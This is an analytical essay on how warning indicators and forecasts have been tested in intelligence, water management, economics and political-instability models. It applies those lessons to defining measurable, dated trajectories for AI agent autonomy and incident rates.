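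Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that Israeli leaders received warnings but hesitated to mobilise, partly because mobilising would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria into preparing for war. An indicator has to be more convincing when the response it triggers is disruptive or risky. Israel had few milder responses available because most of its army consisted of reservists.

American agencies did no better. The Watch Committee met in special session on the morning of 6 October, after the fighting had begun, and still found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive. Analysts who followed Patton's rule about exercises, by then fourteen years old, would have issued a warning in 1973, but also at every earlier Egyptian exercise.

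### Iraq in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022

American analysts made a similar mistake seventeen years later. For a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, they repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reports that Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the mid-1990s, later argued that so many analysts held this assumption that they rarely examined it or noticed how much depended on it.

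MacEachin's remedy was to state such assumptions openly as the "linchpins" of a forecast. Analysts would then look for plausible events that could invalidate a linchpin ("triggers") and for signs that the judgement needed revising ("signposts"). In 1973 this would have meant watching for signs that Egypt had lowered its requirements for war, as well as for signs of war itself. Similarly, a forecast that firms will keep people in charge of their agents because customers insist on it assumes that customers will keep insisting, and customers' attitudes are easier to observe than firms' intentions.

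The clearest success on record is the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. In 2021 and early 2022 the situation looked much like 1973. Russia had massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, and it described its movements the following winter as exercises. US intelligence nevertheless warned that an invasion could come in February 2022 and that President Putin would decide at the last minute. Ikani counts this as a success because the warning described the attack in great detail and the Biden administration accepted it. The warning didn't stop the invasion, but it shouldn't be judged on that basis.

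This case differed from 1973 because the Americans had intelligence on Russia's plans as well as its troops, and because some of the indications were hard to explain as an exercise. In late January 2022, US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the border. Blood spoils within weeks, so an army that only wants to look threatening has little reason to send it. Patton wanted steps like this, which come late and are wasteful if no attack follows, at the end of his lists.

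The French and German governments received the American warnings but weren't persuaded. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani attributes the disbelief partly to the American errors over Iraq's supposed weapons two decades earlier, and partly to the surprise in Washington when Kabul fell in August 2021. Those failures concerned other countries, but they made the correct warning about Ukraine less credible.

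### How organisations shape the reading of indicators

Four years before the 1973 war, Webb (1969) reviewed the psychology behind such errors in *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US defence research centre. Webb describes an observer who compares a group of indicators with "templates", the patterns he has learned from experience to expect. A template also directs the search for evidence, so someone who expects calm tends to notice signs of calm.

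Most of the resulting errors are in the same direction. People fit new information to what they already believe, what they expected and what they have said in public. This habit is usually sensible, since next month tends to resemble this one. It fails when conditions are changing quickly, and Webb points out that indicators are often most valuable then. People also get used to alarming conditions, so that what they would once have considered an emergency comes to seem normal.

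An organisation can correct an individual's bias, but it can also introduce several others. Subordinates shape their reports to suit their superiors, and do the most damage when they guess wrongly what the superior wants. Colleagues talk before they sign a joint report, so a reader mistakes five signatures for five independent opinions. Webb calls this "pseudo-confirmation". The Watch Committee was very exposed to it because it had to produce one text that every agency could accept. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a history of American analysis in the 1970s, Marchio (2026) quotes a CIA paper that called the committee's report bland and blamed compromise language that hid differences between agencies.

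Webb relays remedies from the political scientist Davis Bobrow. An indicator system should belong to people with no programme to defend and no daily operations to run. They should report directly to the most senior decision-maker, and well-informed rivals should have access to the same system. Under these rules, the sales department of a company that makes agents would be a poor choice to run indicators of whether agents are getting safer. Webb's paper is a literature review that draws heavily on anecdote and does not test the remedies. The remedies also have a drawback, because people who are far from operations often know less about them.

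Webb also suggests that controlling errors of interpretation might help more than improving the indicators. The 1973 and 1990 cases support this. It is less clear for AI agents, where some of the basic measurements don't exist yet.

After the October war, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, rebuilt the American warning system. One principle of the reform was that intelligence counts as a warning only if someone tells leaders that it is one. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser and secretary of state, had complained that after every crisis he could read intelligence that had been available beforehand but never reached him. Colby responded with the Alert Memorandum, a short paper about a single danger. A separate Strategic Warning Staff, planned to have ten analysts, took over watching for a major attack by the Soviet Union, its allies, China or North Korea. The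 staff had no daily reports to write, and it tried using Bayesian charts to assess the possibility of a North Korean attack.

Marchio records that the agencies issued 15 Alert Memoranda in the new system's first year, then none between August 1976 and December 1978, after Colby and other supporters of the reform had left. The unrest that brought down the Shah of Iran began during that gap, in the autumn of 1977.

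### Keeping score

This evidence does not show how often warning indicators worked. Davis writes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so the lessons come mostly from failures. One reason for the gap, according to Grabo, is that when a warning leads to action that prevents an attack, nothing happens and nobody notices. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) quotes the Estonian general Martin Herem, who reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description." If the chief warns of war and Estonia mobilises, the enemy may not attack, and the warning will look mistaken.

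Studying only failures produces bad rules. Suppose troops build up on a border 100 times, and 10 of the build-ups end in an attack. Analysts dismiss the build-up as an exercise in 8 of those 10 cases, and in 81 of the 90 that end quietly. An inquiry into the 8 surprises will find that analysts gave the same complacent explanation every time, and may recommend that they never accept it again. But the explanation was right in 81 of the 89 cases in which they gave it. An army that mobilised at every build-up would avoid all 8 surprises but would also mobilise for 90 false alarms, and its government would probably start ignoring the warnings long before the last one.

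Investigators also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from an inquiry of this kind, because the inquiry covers only cases that ended in an attack. They can learn how often a sign appeared before an attack, but not how often it appeared when no attack followed. People who investigate AI agent incidents have the same difficulty. If a company had removed human approval shortly before each of ten serious incidents, the removal would look damning, but many other companies might have done the same without any trouble.

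Several governments have tried to score their forecasts more fully. Riehle describes a 1951 British review of 36 assessments of communist intentions, which found 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The review covered only written forecasts, so the score did not count the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea, which British intelligence had failed altogether to foresee. The reviewers admitted this, and also that they had worded some judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin for error.

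The CIA tried to calculate a "batting average" for its national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s but gave up because too many judgements were vague or concerned decisions inside foreign governments that no one could confirm even years later. A Canadian study by Mandel and Barnes found only 5% false negatives and 7% false positives in forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, though just 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score. Today the US office that grades analysis against nine official standards normally leaves out the one about accuracy. An indicator should therefore include a deadline, a threshold and the source for checking whether it has appeared.

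Since outcomes were so hard to score, some researchers tried to measure the work itself. From late 1976, a team working for the Pentagon's research agency designed a computer system to monitor analysts at military warning centres. Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd (1980) describe it in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)*. The team spent about two months at the centres and divided warning analysis into monitoring, recognising a threat and projecting what would happen next. The system would track the backlog of unread information, how fully analysts related new data to the prescribed steps and methods, and whether they assigned it a meaning.

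Such measures can show that a centre is falling behind or that its analysts stop before reaching a forecast, which Clarkson and colleagues considered perhaps the most serious fault in warning work. They don't measure the quality of the forecast, and Zeira's analysts could have scored well on all of them in October 1973. The three designers conceded that international warning had no satisfactory method of projection. Their most useful idea was probably to store a dated record of earlier judgements. People forget what they used to believe as they learn more, so without such a record, an inquiry will tend to find that the signs had been obvious.

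Ikani's typology, the most recent of these efforts, replaces the choice between success and failure with five grades on three dimensions.

| Grade | Analysis | Communication | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Reaches the right people effectively | Accept the warning and consider action in time |
| Near success | Minor inaccuracies | Minor delays, still in time to act | Understand it, with some doubt about what to do |
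| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion limits the response | Take some action, despite bias or limited interest |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Take only limited action |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Never arrives in time to act | Don't understand, or can't agree on a response |

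On these grades, Israel in 1973 would probably get a significant failure for analysis and a moderate grade for response, since the government mobilised once it believed the warning. In 2022 the analysis that reached Paris and Berlin was good and the failure was almost entirely in the response, so reforming intelligence collection would not have helped either government.

Anyone repairing a list of indicators needs to divide the first column further, because analysis can go wrong in three ways. The indicator fails when it is equally likely with or without an attack, as with Patton's forces that are always ready on a tense border. Collection fails when nobody picks up a sign that is there. The British reviewers of 1951 traced their three errors, all about China, largely to a shortage of intercepted messages and a poor grasp of how Chinese leaders thought. Interpretation fails when analysts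 have the sign but misread it, as in 1973.

Failures of collection and failures of analysis can be hard to tell apart afterwards. No one found the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor, which looks like a failure of collection. But Grabo argues that the United States had enough reconnaissance aircraft to search for the fleet and didn't use them fully because analysts had underestimated the threat.

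Even a correct warning may not lead to action. In October 1990 an American national estimate forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that serious ethnic violence would follow. The forecast was right, but Riehle reports that it had little effect on policy. Senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and didn't accept the conclusion. The estimate also said the United States could do little, which gave officials no reason to spend time on it. An indicator is more likely to affect decisions if it comes with a planned action.

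Ikani's typology improves on a verdict of success or failure, but its grades don't show how many equally strong warnings came to nothing. Its three worked examples are the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the annexation of Crimea, and the danger was real in all three.

### Tests of structured techniques

Controlled experiments can make up for the shortage of scored cases, because the experimenter knows the right answer. The most studied technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, a table of hypotheses and evidence. Intelligence agencies taught it for years with very little testing.

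In an early experiment, published in 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence about the 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. They checked whether participants gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they already favoured. The technique reduced this bias, but only among participants with no experience as analysts. The groups were very small because the 24 people were split by both method and experience.

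David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami ran a more demanding test, published in 2018, with 50 intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the technique and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts judged how likely a person was to belong to each of several fictional tribes. They were told how common various features were in each tribe, so the correct probabilities were known. The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%.

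Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. They found mixed evidence that the technique reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis.

Defenders of structured techniques object that accuracy is the wrong measure. Heuer and Randolph Pherson argued in their textbook that the techniques are meant to bring neglected alternatives into view, show an analyst's reasoning to colleagues and help groups work together. An analyst working alone on a puzzle about tribes, after a few hours of training, gets few of those benefits. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, and 50 people are too few to rule out a small gain. But agencies adopted the technique largely because it was supposed to reduce error, and its supporters have not yet produced a trial in which experienced analysts reach better conclusions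 with it.

In the 2018 experiment, however, the analysts who used the technique were better than the others at judging how useful each piece of information was, even though they then combined the pieces badly. This is encouraging for anyone choosing indicators, because drawing up a list depends on picking out diagnostic evidence, which can then be combined using arithmetic.

The Indicators Validator, which relies on the same skill, seems never to have been tested in a published controlled study. The closest is Ramsey and Boerner's comparison of five judges, which measured only how much the judges agreed. A proper test would give two groups past crises they didn't recognise and have only one group use the Validator to choose indicators. It would then check which group's indicators better separated the crises that ended in war from those that ended quietly. Crises that ended quietly would be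 harder to find because they seldom prompt an official inquiry.

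## The record of scenario signposts and statistical early warning

Business planners also use indicators, which they call signposts. The practice developed at the oil company Shell, where a team under Pierre Wack began writing contrasting scenarios for the oil market in the early 1970s so that managers would consider a sudden shortage before one came. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario planning in the 1980s, made choosing signposts one of the last steps of his method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Once planners have written their scenarios, they pick a few events that would show early on which one is unfolding.

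In Schwartz's best-known example, from 1983, Shell's planners had described one future in which the Soviet Union carried on much as before and another in which it opened to the West. By his account, they told the company's directors to expect the second if a little-known official called Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev became leader in 1985, and the opening followed. The signpost was specific and easy to observe. But Schwartz told the story after he knew the outcome, and one success means little without a count of the signposts that misled Shell or never appeared.

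*Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by James Dewar and three colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, starts from a plan instead of a set of futures. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and ask which could fail during its lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose a signpost that would show it weakening, "shaping" actions to help keep it true, and "hedging" actions in case it fails. Suppose a bank lets AI agents propose payments on the assumption that its staff have time to check each one. The signpost might be the average time per check falling below ten seconds. Hiring more checkers would be a shaping action, and capping the size of payments would be a hedging action. MacEachin gave CIA analysts much the same advice about linchpins.

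A third method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, ties each signpost to a trigger value and a particular action. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, describe its use in Dutch water management. Planners estimate when the present measures will stop meeting their objective, called the tipping point, and subtract the time a replacement would take. If a dike will fall below the safety standard in 2060 and a new one takes 25 years to plan and build, the government must decide by 2035. The signpost therefore has to reach its trigger value before 2035, even if the dike is still safe then.

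Some signposts measure performance, such as yearly flood damage, and others measure the environment, such as the sea level. Officials find flood damage more convincing because it is what they are trying to prevent. But building, farming and luck also affect damage, so a trend usually shows up sooner in the sea level. Haasnoot and colleagues also suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A trend that chance would produce up to a quarter of the time might justify a study, while a large investment would normally need that probability to be below 5%.

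There is very little evidence that signposts work. In a 2018 review, Haasnoot and colleagues found that most studies had relied on expert judgement to choose signposts and trigger values. The Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan against floods and water shortages, had appointed a Signal Group of ten experts but did not plan to apply its monitoring system until the following year. The group had already warned of faster sea-level rise and heavier rain. The sea-level warning led to more research but no change to the plan. Some people involved doubted that the programme needed signposts, since it already reviewed its plans every six years.

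*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* reports that the literature offered no criteria for judging in advance whether a signpost would be effective. It proposes four: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. A signpost could meet all of them and still be wrong. A count of how many signposts in a large set appeared, and how many of those pointed to the right future, would settle whether signposts work, but nobody seems to have published one.

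### A test on simulated rivers

The closest thing to a test used simulated river flows. In *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015) studied how soon measurements of the Rhine could show that climate change was affecting its flow. They used weather records for 1961 to 1995 to generate 20 artificial century-long weather series that differed only by chance. They then altered each series gradually to match a moderate and a warm climate scenario, and used a river model to calculate daily flows from 2001 to 2100.

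This gave them 20 runs without climate change and 20 for each scenario. An indicator gave a signal in a run when its value left the range of all the runs without climate change. These are the results for the warm scenario:

| Indicator | First run to signal | Half of the runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2003 | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year with flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2003 | 2029 | 2050 |
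| Lowest flow expected once in ten years | 2020 | 2078 | 2096 |
| Highest flow expected once in ten years | 2016 | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Average flow, December to March | 2030 | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

Every row covers the same river and the same warming, but average summer flow would have an even chance of showing a signal by 2024, while the ten-year low flow would not until 2078.

Natural variability causes most of the delay. If an indicator drifts by b each year and fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ, the drift takes kσ/b years to reach k standard deviations, so halving the fluctuations halves the wait. A four-month average uses every day's flow, so wet and dry weeks partly cancel out. A once-in-ten-years extreme occurs only about three times in 30 years, so one unusual year can change the estimate a lot. Haasnoot and colleagues found that a signal in the ten-year low flow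 could appear and later disappear.

Counts of incidents behave similarly. If serious agent incidents happen independently and average 4 a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of 2, the square root of its average, and no one could tell a 25% increase from luck. For minor incidents that average 400 a year, the standard deviation is 20, so a 25% increase would be five standard deviations. But minor incidents can substitute for serious ones only if the two rise and fall together. Likewise, the Dutch planners can treat falling summer flows as a warning of winter floods only because their climate scenario includes both.

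In the river test's moderate scenario, none of the five low-flow indicators tested had given a signal in half of the runs by 2100. A river that behaves normally would therefore be evidence against the warm scenario but would do little to distinguish moderate change from no change. The test also could not produce false alarms among its 20 unchanged runs, because those runs define the normal range. Another unchanged run would have a 1 in 21 chance of falling below all 20 in any given year, so real monitors should expect occasional false alarms.

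The researchers also showed some of the simulated centuries to students and water professionals, a few decades at a time, and asked what they would do. They played one version as a game more than 50 times. In a session with analysts from the Delta Programme, 50 years passed without severe flooding, although the simulated climate was warming throughout. One participant said nothing was happening and concluded that no measures were necessary. Two peak flows followed between 2055 and 2060, and the group began taking drastic measures.

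Participants often took floods as a sign of climate change and generally overlooked low flows, even though peak flows were among the worst indicators. People who follow AI agents may be prone to the same mistake, since an agent deleting a database is more likely to make news than a slow change in how often users override their agents.

### Currency crises

Economists who try to predict currency crises have past crises to study. In a currency crisis, investors abandon a country's currency, and either the exchange rate collapses or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed what is now known as the signals method. They tracked monthly indicators such as exports and the real exchange rate, and set a threshold for each one at a percentile of its past values in the same country. An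 indicator that crossed its threshold signaled that a crisis might follow within 24 months.

Every month in the record then falls into one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one:

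Noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

This ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so lower is better and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is uninformative. Kaminsky and her colleagues chose the threshold that minimized the ratio.

That rule can select a threshold that misses most crises. Over 26 years, a country with three crises might have 72 months in the periods before them and 240 quiet months. One threshold gives signals in 36 of the pre-crisis months and 48 of the quiet ones, a ratio of 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. A stricter threshold gives signals in 9 pre-crisis months and 6 quiet ones, a ratio of 0.025/0.125, or 0.2. The rule selects the stricter threshold, but all nine correct signals might have come before the same crisis, with no warning of the other two. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed crisis does compared with a false alarm, which the ratio doesn't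 take into account.

The Asian crises of 1997 and 1998 were an early test of statistical warning methods. Kaminsky (2000) compared 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian economies had been in distress beforehand, like most of the others, despite many claims that these were a new kind of crisis that no one could have forecast. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that the signals method anticipated some of the Asian crises fairly well but had several weaknesses.

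*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reviews later work. In a comparison published in 1999, the signals method did slightly worse than a standard regression model, and both did better than guessing. Edison later confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries, but it gave many false alarms and couldn't predict when a crisis would start. A finance ministry could use the method to decide which countries to examine more closely, but an investor who sold a currency at every signal could lose money for years.

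### Recessions and revised data

A forecaster who tests an indicator on today's statistics may be using numbers that nobody had at the time. The US Leading Economic Index is the classic case. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes the index, which combines ten monthly series, including building permits, share prices, new claims for unemployment insurance and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. It looks excellent on past data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) write in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* that it turned before the economy did at every peak and trough since 1959.

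In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the index month by month, using the figures available to forecasters at the time. The index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production when they used revised data, but the improvement disappeared with the original data, and in many cases a forecast based only on past industrial production did best (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*).

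Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and the figures for the latest months, which matter most to a forecaster, change a lot. Heij and colleagues found that annualised growth in industrial production for the second half of 2007, just before a severe recession, was revised from 0.8% to 2.2%. For a broader index of current economic conditions, the correlation between the first and final figures for monthly growth was only 0.55.

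Hindsight can also enter through the choice of components, since it is easy to find ten series that fit the past when there are only six or seven recessions to fit. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's compilers had picked series because they fitted past recessions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked for the Conference Board, replied that most changes to the list were due to better or discontinued statistics, and that the index improved real-time forecasts even when they used each version as originally published. But they acknowledged that the 1996 changes had removed two false signals from the index's history, so the current version appears to have made fewer mistakes than forecasters faced at the time.

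Later tests gave mixed results. Heij and colleagues found that from 1989 to 2009 the index helped forecast industrial production in real time, reducing the average squared error by 10% to 15%. It didn't help forecast the broader index of current conditions, which it is designed to lead. McGuckin and Ozyildirim had found that it did. A later paper by the same two researchers and Victor Zarnowitz reported similar positive results, but Heij and colleagues attribute these partly to models that used figures from after the forecast date.

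The index then gave a long false alarm. In December 2022, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected a recession starting around the end of that year or early in 2023, but none came. According to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Leading Indicator Still Misleading*, the index fell in January 2024 for the 23rd month in a row, one short of the record set in 2007–2009, while the index of current conditions reached a new high. The Conference Board then withdrew its forecast. A spokesperson, quoted in The Capital Spectator's *The US Leading Economic Index Takes One For The Team*, explained that six of the ten components had improved over the previous six months.

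The error probably arose partly because several components concern manufacturing, while spending on services kept the economy growing after the pandemic. The length of the decline added less evidence than it seemed to, because mostly the same causes lowered the index each month.

### Political instability and low base rates

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) describes one of the best-documented early-warning models. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built it with CIA funding to forecast civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar upheavals two years ahead. Their data covered 1955 to 2003 and contained 141 such episodes. They compared each of the 117 usable episodes with three stable countries from the same region and year.

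The researchers tried dozens of variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies split into uncompromising factions. The model correctly classified a little over 80% of both unstable and stable cases, and neural networks did not do substantially better.

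The harder test covered nearly every country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers estimated the model using only earlier data and counted the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms. Each entry in the table is one country in one year.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

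The model caught 86% of the onsets and was right about 81% of the stable cases, but only 18 of its 251 alarms, or 7%, came before an onset. Most of the alarms were false because the base rate was low, as with the hypothetical regulator's alarm. Instability began in only 1.7% of the cases. For half of the alarms to be correct with the same number of hits, the model could have raised only 18 false alarms instead of 233.

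The alarms had looked much more reliable in the matched sample because a quarter of its cases were onsets, by design. At the reported accuracy, about 59% of alarms in that sample would have been correct. Testing an indicator of agent failures on equal numbers of failed and successful deployments will overstate the reliability of its alarms in the same way.

Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The model classified 81% of all cases correctly, but someone who predicted "stable" for every country in every year would have scored 98% and missed every onset of instability. The model's alarms were still very informative, since instability was about 24 times as likely to begin after an alarm as without one. Some of the false alarms were also just early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly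 70% within ten. A country that stays at high risk for a decade without becoming unstable also counts as ten false alarms.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers had chosen their four variables using data up to 2003, so only the weights were set without hindsight. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined the model on later years in *The Future is a Moving Target*. According to PoliSciData's summary of their study, *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, the model's accuracy declined significantly after 2004, and the Arab uprisings were not the only reason.

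### What AI agents lack

The statistical systems made many errors, but outsiders could find and count them. The researchers defined the outcome, collected many past cases, applied a fixed rule and published the misses along with the hits. Scenario planners have rarely done any of this.

For AI agents, the outcome is still poorly defined. Goldstone and colleagues counted a civil war only if it caused at least 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year. In most cases, they counted a loss of democracy only if a country fell six or more points on a 21-point scale within three years. There is no comparable rule for how many firms must reduce their agents' autonomy, and by how much, before a retreat has begun, and incident databases use different definitions of an incident. Researchers can solve this problem by choosing definitions and keeping to them.

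The lack of past cases is harder to fix, but researchers could study smaller units, such as companies that gave an agent permission to make purchases and later withdrew it. A few hundred companies observed every quarter would soon provide thousands of cases. These cases would not be fully independent, because many companies use the same few models and one faulty update could affect them all at once. A rule that works for single companies also might not work for a whole economy.

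People who monitor agents can already fix their rules in advance and publish their errors. They would also have to save a dated copy of the incident data each month, as economists do with production figures. Tens of thousands of agent incidents became public in September 2026, and many of them had presumably happened earlier. If a database lists them by the month they occurred, a researcher in 2028 may find a clear rise in early 2026 and conclude that an alarm based on incident counts would have worked, even though no one watching the counts at the time could have seen the rise.

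## Describing rival trajectories so that evidence can separate them

Suppose one consultant predicts that AI agents will transform most offices within a few years, and another predicts that offices will adopt them gradually. Two years later, half of large firms use agents to handle invoices and complaints, while people still approve most payments. Both consultants can claim to have been right. Neither said what counts as a transformation or how fast "gradually" is, so nobody can work out how probable this outcome was under either prediction or calculate the likelihood ratio between them.

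Vague expectations can also swing while the facts barely change. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the work people do. Belief that AGI was close spread through the AI world around the start of 2025 and faded later that year, though AI had kept getting a bit more useful every month. By early 2026, many experts were again predicting very rapid progress.

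Specifying a number and a date makes this kind of drift harder. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that very fast progress might have produced, by the time of writing, AI systems that could complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, half the time. AI systems had not reached that level, and the author concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely.

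### From a decision to dated ranges

Planners should start from the decision they need to make, because it determines which differences between futures matter. An insurer needs to know the trend in incidents per unit of use, but has little reason to care whether American or Chinese companies build the models. A legislator considering a rule on human approval needs to know how much autonomy firms already give their agents.

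The next step is to choose a few dimensions, because each one multiplies the number of possible futures. With three levels per dimension, two dimensions give 9 combinations and four give 81. Autonomy and incidents per unit of use are enough for both the insurer and the legislator, and they define the four working trajectories: supervised growth, safe delegation, unsafe delegation and retreat. The incident rate distinguishes safe from unsafe delegation, but it could rise or fall under either supervised growth or retreat.

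Planners then replace words such as "fast" with dated ranges for something they can measure. They could measure autonomy as the share of consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, that agents take without a person's approval. They could measure the incident rate as the number of harmful incidents per million agent actions. In this invented example, autonomy is 20% and the incident rate is 10 at the end of 2026.

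| Trajectory | Share without approval, end of 2027 | Share without approval, end of 2029 | Incidents per million, end of 2027 | Incidents per million, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised growth | 15–30% | 15–35% | 6–12 | 3–12 |
| Safe delegation | 25–45% | 60–90% | 6–11 | 1–5 |
| Unsafe delegation | 25–45% | 60–90% | 8–16 | 15–60 |
| Retreat | 10–30% | 0–10% | 8–18 | 2–20 |

The last step is to mark when the ranges separate. At the end of 2027, a share of 28% and a rate of 9 would fit all four trajectories. By the end of 2029, no pair of values fits more than one trajectory. A legislator who has to decide in 2027 therefore needs indicators that change before autonomy and incident rates do.

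The ranges also yield likelihood ratios. Suppose each is an 80% range, with a 10% chance of a higher value and a 10% chance of a lower one. Under supervised growth, the chance of a share above 30% at the end of 2027 is then 10%. Under safe delegation, if all values from 25% to 45% are equally likely, it is 10% plus three-quarters of 80%, or 70%. A share above 30% would therefore favour safe delegation over supervised growth by 7 to 1. It wouldn't help distinguish safe from unsafe delegation, and neither would the change in a coding agent's default settings.

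Without intermediate dates, planners would have to wait until 2029 to learn anything. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses this problem in Anthropic's forecast. Its author gives the forecast around a 6% chance of coming true, works out what the preceding months would have to look like, and wishes Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions itself.

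The 2029 ranges leave gaps. If agents took 45% of consequential actions without approval, none of the four trajectories would fit well, and planners should rewrite the trajectories instead of picking the closest one. Retreat may begin as unsafe delegation, since failures often come before the withdrawal, so the two are mutually exclusive only if planners fix the date on which they will classify the outcome.

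Total use, spending and raw incident counts are much less useful for telling the trajectories apart. The next table continues the invented example from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029.

| Measure | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | × 4 | × 20 | × 12 | × 0.7 |
| Spending on agents | × 3 | × 8 | × 6 | × 0.8 |
| Harmful incidents | × 3 | × 6 | × 36 | × 0.6 |
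| Incidents per million actions | 10 → 7.5 | 10 → 3 | 10 → 30 | 10 → 9 |
| Share without approval | 20% → 25% | 20% → 75% | 20% → 75% | 20% → 5% |

Use, spending and incidents all rise in three of the four trajectories. Incidents rise twice as much under safe delegation as under supervised growth, although each action is less than half as likely to cause one. A 36-fold rise in incidents would stand out only if people kept reporting the same share of them. Even a retreat could start with all three totals rising, if firms withdrew autonomy in 2029 after a two-year boom.

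### AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and CFG's scenarios

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the best-known dated scenario for AI, on 3 April 2025, and tried to make it "as concrete and quantitative as possible". Over the course of 2027, AI in the scenario goes from automating all coding to automating AI research and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The scenario follows a single path, with no ranges around it, that splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. So they thought from the start that these events would probably happen later than in the scenario.

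*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published the same month, is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over a similarly long period, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow adoption and strict "speed limits" on progress.

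The view that AI is a "normal" technology is compatible with many outcomes. According to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, displace some jobs and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up. A surge of agent incidents followed by strict new rules would therefore fit this view, but it would also fit a much faster trajectory. To test the view, planners have to look for something it makes improbable.

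The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers. It describes five scenarios, each with two endings, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ in whether automated research brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or many compete. In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest, but coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026. In Big AI, a few companies sell very capable agents that still need human oversight.

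CFG built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables. It counts AI research as automated, for instance, if agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold. It counts agents as economically useful if they can reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. The variables allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

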